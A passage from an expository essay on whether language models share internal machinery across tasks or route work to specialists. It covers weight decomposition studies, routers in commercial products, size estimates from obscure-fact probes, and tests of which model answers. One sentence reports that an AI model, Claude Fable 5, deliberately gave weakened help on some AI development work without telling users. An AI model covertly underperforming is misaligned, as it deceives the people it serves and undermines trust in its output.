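leaving out the scaling that transformers apply first. The term Wv acts as a bias that depends on the task. If it silences all but a different group of neurons for each task, the layer is a switch like the one in the first section. If Wv is small, roughly the same neurons work on every task and the signal only adjusts their output. The difference lies in W, so a researcher could extract the same v from both networks.

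Suppose a network answers questions about countries. With sharing, it could retrieve one record for France, containing Paris, French and the euro, and use the task signal to pick a fact from it. With switching, it would have separate tables for capitals, languages and currencies, each with its own entry for France, and the signal would pick a table. In either network, replacing the "language" signal with the "capital" signal would change the answer from French to Paris.

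Ablation would distinguish a network that has a single record for France from one that has separate tables for capitals and languages. The researcher could find what the network uses to look up France in questions about capitals, remove it, and then ask which language people speak there. A network with a single record would now fail, while one with separate tables would still answer correctly. The test is cleaner because the researcher can set the signal directly and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

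### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

The neurons, heads and layers in a network's architecture diagram may not be the units it computes with. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the weights instead. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on text from the Pile, the collection used to test Mixtral's experts. About 28 million of those parameters are in 24 weight matrices outside the token table, and their method splits these matrices into rank-one pieces.

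A rank-one piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For example, a piece might read (1, −1) and write (2, 1). Given the input (5, 3), it computes 5 − 3 = 2 and outputs 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). Given (3, 3), it outputs (0, 0). Its matrix has the rows (2, −2) and (1, −1).

The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition. It leaves the language model itself unchanged and trains the pieces to meet several demands at once:

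1. The pieces of each matrix must add up to that matrix. A remainder, which training keeps small, makes up any difference. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.
2. An auxiliary network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A penalty on these estimates pushes the method to explain each token with as few pieces as possible.
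4. The method removes unnecessary pieces, partly or completely, in random combinations. The model's output should hardly change.
5. The method also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains against that. This is the adversarial step.
6. A further penalty falls on pieces that are necessary at many tokens, which encourages the method to split a piece that does several jobs.

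The adversarial step deals with pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might appear unnecessary. But removing only one shifts the output by 5. The search would find this case, and the method would then have to count both pieces as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. Processing a token required an average of 205 of those 9,972 pieces, or 2.1%.

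| Layer | Pieces in use | Average number needed at a token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Given the matrices' dimensions, a piece of an attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and a piece of a feed-forward matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 pieces therefore take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices. All 9,972 pieces together take between 15 and 38 million. So the network uses few of its pieces on any one token, but this doesn't mean that most of its weights are spare.

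The figure of 205 is probably too low for a complete account of the model. When the researchers ran the model with only the pieces marked as necessary, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces also held up only moderately well against the adversarial search, which changed the output somewhat after 20 steps and ruined it after 160.

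In a switching network, the pieces should fall into groups that are each needed for one task and idle in the others, whereas in a sharing network many pieces should be needed for several tasks. An average of 205 pieces per token is compatible with both, because a network can use few pieces at each token and still use nearly all of them over a whole task. If every token needed a random 2.1% of the pieces, for example, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 87% of them, and one of 200 tokens about 98%, although the pieces used in real text aren't random. To compare tasks, a researcher would need to collect all the pieces that each one uses over a long text. The published averages come from the mixed text of the Pile, so they don't separate one task from another.

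The mechanisms that Bushnaq and colleagues studied in detail perform small operations, such as passing information on from the previous token, closing brackets, and choosing between "his" and "her". Code, mathematics and ordinary prose all contain brackets, so one mechanism for closing them could serve all three. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, which is another reason to be careful with circuits made of whole heads.

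However, a piece that is necessary in many tasks isn't always a shared mechanism. In Gibson's "ping pong" design, many specialists start from the same block of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that eight such specialists can add up to a single rank-one piece, which is necessary whenever any of the eight is active and so would look like machinery common to eight tasks. The sixth demand should break up such bundles of specialists, but the researchers saw signs that some pieces still did two unrelated jobs.

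Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied an earlier version of the approach to the smallest GPT-2 model, using one sentence about Kobe Bryant and basketball and another about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces across the two sentences. Suppressing the pieces specific to one athlete made the model less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. This double dissociation is weak evidence of how the model is organised, because any design has to store different facts separately, and the same machinery could still retrieve both.

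*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) extends the idea to a much larger model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the model's final output as the training signal, which becomes harder to do in a deep network. The newer method instead requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. It also ties each piece to one feature of the model's activity, which determines when the piece is active.

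Cao and colleagues split one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, an attention output matrix in layer 17, into 36,864 pieces, with an average of 32 active at a time. They chose the figure of 32 in advance, so it doesn't measure how sparse the model is. To test whether the pieces had recognisable jobs, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece. For pieces of a matrix from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 20%, no better than chance, for pieces found with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. These results make it more plausible that researchers could decompose a large model in full, but decomposing a single matrix can't show whether two tasks use the same path through the network.

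### Regrouping a dense layer into experts

Since a token needs so few pieces, engineers can regroup a trained dense layer's neurons into experts, as *Relax Within, Balance Across* does. This works because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

y = Σ ReLU(wⱼ · x) uⱼ,

where wⱼ contains the weights into neuron j and uⱼ the weights out of it. (The formula leaves out the biases.) Adding the neurons up group by group gives the same total. Any dense layer of this kind is therefore already a mixture of experts with every expert switched on.

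The conversion saves computation only if a router can skip some of the groups. The error is then the sum of the skipped groups' outputs, which is zero if all the neurons in them were inactive. A good conversion puts neurons that are active together into the same group.

The groups may still not specialise in a task. Suppose a layer has eight neurons in four pairs, and every token activates exactly one pair. A router can then skip the other three pairs without any loss. If arithmetic uses only the first two pairs and grammar only the last two, the layer contains two specialists. If both tasks use all four pairs, but at different tokens, every neuron serves both tasks. The number of experts and the share of neurons skipped per token are the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher has to delete groups for the whole of a task and measure the harm to that task and to others, as with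 built-in experts.

The ablation results suggest that real models lie between these extremes. The neurons that matter most for grammar are largely separate from those that matter most for reasoning, so some of the groups could be nearly specialised. Within a domain, however, most of the top neurons differ between tasks, and even between examples of the same task. This looks more like a large collection of small parts, with a few used for each token, than a set of complete programs. Different domains could use different regions of this collection and still share many operations.

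If a network contained a separate, complete program for each task, it would hold duplicates of the operations those tasks share. A program for code and a program for mathematics would each need its own way of closing brackets, just as the small networks trained on two sums learned addition twice. Researchers can use decomposed weights to look for such copies. They can take a simple operation that two tasks both need, find the pieces that carry it out in each task, and remove them one set at a time. If the network has two copies, removing one will harm only one of the tasks.

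## Judging a closed system from outside

To remove one copy of an operation and look for a second, a researcher needs access to the model's weights, which the companies behind most leading models keep secret. These companies generally don't publish parameter counts either. An outsider can study a model's answers, speed and price, and read what the company discloses.

### Several models under one name

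OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described GPT-5 as "a unified system", but the name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, for harder problems. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, how complex it was, whether it needed tools and whether the user asked for more thought. When a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. At least four models could answer as GPT-5, which makes it an everyday example of separate models behind an external router.

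OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. The product's behaviour could therefore change while the models stayed the same. OpenAI also said it planned to combine these abilities in a single model "in the near future".

OpenAI soon removed much of the router's role. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for the other paid plans in March 2026.

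GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026 and let paying users set the amount of thinking themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol handles the four levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra handles the highest, Pro. This is closer to the single model OpenAI had planned, if one model name means one set of weights. But subscribers to the $200 plan who used up their weekly Pro allowance moved automatically to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was already replacing with GPT-6.2 by late November, as Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

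Google also routes questions by difficulty. In November 2025, it announced that its search engine would send the hardest questions to Gemini 3 and simpler ones to faster models when generating AI answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts network, so a hard question could pass through an external router and then the many small routers inside the model.

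Other routers choose a model based on risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic's system is more elaborate. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Opus 5 takes over many flagged requests about biology and a few about developing AI models, while Opus 4.8 takes over those about offensive hacking techniques. Anthropic's apps label each answer with the model that wrote it.

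All the models behind these routers are general-purpose. The routers choose between them by difficulty, usage limits or risk, and none of the companies describes one model for law and another for history. So an outsider can't infer much from a router about whether a model's own abilities are separate.

### One score from two models

Routing requests between models can make test scores misleading. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers struggled with Claude Fable 5, an earlier version. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

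The testing company Vals AI calculated Fable 5's scores in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the first score. On the company's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many tests could have hidden the substitution.

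An outsider can also mistake a change within one model for a switch to another. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with some AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It now lists such requests among those that trigger a visible switch to another model.

Tone is not much help in spotting a switch between models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that the company deliberately made quick answers and longer reasoning more alike in tone and behaviour, so they may sound similar whether or not the same weights produce both.

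### Estimating size from obscure facts

If a company doesn't publish a model's size, an outsider can try to estimate it from how much the model knows. For this purpose, Li built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a set of 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, or a minor computer scientist's field and one of their papers. A model can't work out the answers, so it must have stored them to answer correctly, and each parameter can hold only a few bits.

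Li used six models of increasing ability to sort the questions into seven levels of difficulty. Questions that a model with 0.5 billion parameters couldn't answer, but one with 7.6 billion could, went into the second level. Li dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, because their answers were often ambiguous. A later check removed 89 more, most of them about people or places that share a name with others.

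Li then tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores. The slope is 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Combined with Li's published estimates, this gives roughly

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1%. Solving for the logarithm gives (71.1 − 24.2)/15.9 = 2.95, and therefore about 890 billion parameters.

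| Closed model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.89 trillion | 0.28–2.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The line has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, but even a coarse method can fit well across 93 models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. The 90% interval, which extends about threefold in each direction, is more informative. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three.

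Because the scale is logarithmic, five extra points double the estimated size. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, was allowed to reason before answering, its score rose by 17.3 points, which corresponds to twelve times as many parameters, although its weights were the same. Refusals lower the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, taken literally, would make it 22 times smaller. The drop was mostly due to Sonnet 4 declining to answer. On one of the harder levels, it refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model.

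Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits. This probably applies to the low figure for Claude Opus 4.8, since later versions of Opus refuse more often. Li also excluded some open models from the calibration because they refused too much or later training had damaged their scores, but nobody can be sure which closed models to exclude.

Estimates above 1 trillion parameters are especially uncertain because the calibration included almost no models of that size. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion published parameters, could now help fill that gap.

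In the 41 mixture-of-experts networks that Li tested, the total parameter count predicted the score with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the active count. The method therefore gives a rough estimate of total size, which is the figure used in the counting argument.

### Estimating size from price and speed

Speed depends mainly on the active parameters. To produce a token, the hardware usually has to read every active weight from memory, so within one conversation

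tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second / (bytes per weight × active parameters).

Suppose a company's chips can read 20 trillion bytes per second and each weight takes one byte. A model that produces 200 tokens per second can then have at most 100 billion active parameters. If the company stores each weight in half a byte, the limit rises to 200 billion, and with twice as many chips it rises to 400 billion. Some systems also produce several tokens each time they read the weights, which raises the limit further.

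An outsider can also estimate the number of active parameters from price, because a model with more of them costs more to run. But the outsider has to guess how many requests the company processes together and how much profit it makes. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more.

A high price may also reflect more computation on each answer rather than a larger model. Li tested four of OpenAI's Pro models, which spend longer on a problem. Three of them scored only 0.8 to 1.2 points higher on obscure facts than the ordinary versions, which corresponds to at most 1.2 times as many parameters. In the fourth pair, the difference was 5.5 points.

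### Different designs with the same numbers

Suppose one company runs a single network with 3 trillion parameters. Another runs ten models with 300 billion parameters each, all trained on different fields, and a router that always picks the right one. If the ten models know entirely different facts, they can store about as much as the single network. Both systems would then get the same score on Li's questions and the same estimated size.

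In practice, the ten models would share some knowledge, such as everyday vocabulary. If this took up 100 billion parameters in each model, counting it only once would lower the estimate from 3 trillion parameters to 2.1 trillion (100 billion + 10 × 200 billion), a difference well within the threefold margin of error.

Estimating the active parameters as well doesn't show whether a system is one network or many. The ten models have 3 trillion parameters in total, of which 300 billion are active at a time, and a single mixture-of-experts network could have the same total and active counts. A dense network of the same total size would be much slower on the same hardware, so a reliable measurement of speed might rule it out. That measurement still wouldn't show how much of the system the tasks share.

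A router can also distort the estimate. Short factual questions look easy, so a product that routes by difficulty might send nearly all of them to its fast model. The estimate would then reflect the size of the fast model, even if a much larger one answered the harder requests.

The methods have a more basic weakness as evidence for sharing. The counting argument shows sharing when a system is too small to hold separate specialists, so it needs an upper limit on total size. Stored facts give only a lower limit, because a model may store facts that don't appear in its answers. Speed gives an upper limit, but only on the active parameters. The top of Li's interval could serve as the upper limit on total size, but only if the closed model stores facts about as efficiently as the open ones did. For GPT-5.5, the top of the interval is 15.1 trillion parameters, which leaves room for a great many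 specialists.

### Testing which model answers

A tester can check whether two services run the same model instead of estimating its size. One way is to send both services the same prompts many times and compare the answers. If the two sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, measure the difference between those sets, and repeat this many times. A real difference should be larger than nearly all of the random ones.

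Li cites a study by Irena Gao and colleagues, who used this kind of test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Because anyone can download Llama's weights, the researchers could compare each service with the original model. Using only about ten answers per prompt, they found that 11 of the 31 differed.

If a service's answers differ from the original model's, the service may still be running that model with less precisely stored weights or different settings. For a closed model, testers have no original to compare with. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, but that detects only change. If a product sends 70% of a certain kind of question to one model and 30% to another in both months, the comparison won't reveal that there are two models, because the two sets of answers will match.

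LLMmap, which Li also mentions, recognises models from their characteristic answers. It picked the right one from 42 known versions more than 95% of the time. This method could reveal that two known models are offered under one name, but it can't identify a model that nobody has offered separately.

Li's own test compares wrong answers. Two models may give the same correct answer simply because it is true, but they are unlikely to produce the same wrong one independently. For each pair of models, Li took the difficult questions that both answered wrongly and calculated how often their answers matched. For pairs from different companies, the median was zero. For models that share weights, it was usually between 30% and 55%.

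GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro matched on 56% of these questions. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier description of the Pro version as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for more parallel computation. But Li tested closed models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, and not through ChatGPT. OpenAI gave developers direct access to gpt-5-thinking, so both sets of answers may have come from that model. The match therefore doesn't show whether gpt-5-main had the same weights as gpt-5-thinking.

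These tests often use few questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to three of 33 questions (9%). Li treats a rate below 10% as a sign of separate training, so one more match would have put the pair above that threshold. Models that refuse many questions make the problem worse, because a refusal gives the tester no answer to compare.

Models can also match without sharing weights. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its wrong answers with each of four models from four different companies. It can hardly have the same weights as all four, and Li suspects that its developers trained it on text generated by several other models. A match is therefore evidence of a common history, in either the weights or the data.

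A tester could also look for matching wrong answers within one product by asking the same obscure question on its own and in the middle of a programming task. The same unusual mistake in both places would suggest that the same weights had answered. Different mistakes would be weaker evidence of separate weights, because a single model can change its guess when the context changes. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out internal switching, since the two requests might use the same table of facts but separate components for everything else.

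### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This can look like evidence for a single general ability that all the tests draw on. Psychologists have argued about the same inference in people for more than a century.

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Spearman proposed that every test measures a general factor, g, plus something specific to that test. If test i depends on g with weight aᵢ, the correlation between two tests is

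rᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ.

Tests with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72. Real scores fitted this pattern quite well.

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, replied in 1916 with artificial scores made from dice throws. The scores showed Spearman's pattern, although Thomson had built them without any general factor. He later suggested that the mind contains very many small elements, or bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them.

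The mathematics is short. Suppose there are n independent bonds that vary equally from person to person, and that a score is the sum of the bonds a test uses. Test i uses a random fraction pᵢ of them, so the variance of its scores is proportional to npᵢ. Two tests have npᵢpⱼ bonds in common on average, which gives their covariance. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

rᵢⱼ = npᵢpⱼ / (√(npᵢ) × √(npⱼ)) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

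This is Spearman's formula with √pᵢ in place of aᵢ. If one test uses 81% of the bonds and another uses 64%, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as before. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether the scores come from one general ability or from overlapping samples of many small ones.

Thomson's version resembles what researchers found inside language models, where each task seems to use its own selection from a large collection of small parts. In his version the tests still share some parts, but scores can correlate across AI systems without any sharing. Suppose every company builds a system from two specialist models, one for law and one for mathematics, with no parameters in common. Companies with more money and data will tend to have better specialists in both subjects, so the two scores will rise together across companies.

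Li's data suggest how strong this effect could be. Size accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, among 30 open models, and 52% of the variation on GPQA Diamond among 30 models with published scores. If the models were comparable, size alone would produce a correlation of √0.71 × √0.52, or about 0.6, between the two tests. Release dates add to this correlation, because newer models of the same size do better on both tests.

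Correlations of this kind compare one model with another. To find out whether two abilities depend on each other within a single model, an experimenter has to change one ability and measure the other.

### Tasks that combine two skills

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which makes such an experiment possible from outside. A customer could train the model on invented facts in English, then ask about them in Spanish or in the middle of a programming task. If the new facts turn up in all of these settings, the different kinds of request rely on at least some of the same stored knowledge. The result would apply only to the model the customer trained, and wouldn't show how many other models the company's product uses.

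A tester who can only send requests can try tasks that need two skills in the same answer, such as explaining a chemical reaction in rhyming Welsh. Suppose a system's router can pick only one of two models, a chemistry model that can't write Welsh or a poetry model that can't explain chemistry. The system would fail, however good each model was in its own field. A network that can use both skills together might succeed.

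An evaluator has to compare the result with the system's performance on each skill alone. If a system gets 90% of the chemistry questions right and writes acceptable Welsh verse 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it should manage both about 81% of the time. A score of 30% would suggest the skills don't combine well. But a single network could have this problem too, perhaps because its training data contained few examples of such combinations. The combinations also need to be unusual and numerous, so that the system is unlikely to have a specialist for each one.

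Success at explaining chemistry in verse would rule out only the crudest collection of specialists, one that sends each whole request to a single model. The router that Quirke and colleagues propose can divide a request, so one model could work out the chemistry and another could turn the explanation into verse. A tester can make this harder with a task in which each skill keeps affecting the other, such as a French story built around a chess game, where every move changes the plot and the plot limits the next move. Two specialists could still do this task by taking turns.

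A router between capable general-purpose models wouldn't need to divide the task. If gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking could each explain chemistry in Welsh verse, GPT-5 would pass the test whichever one the router chose. The tester would learn that the chosen model could combine the two skills, but not which model it was or how many others GPT-5 included.
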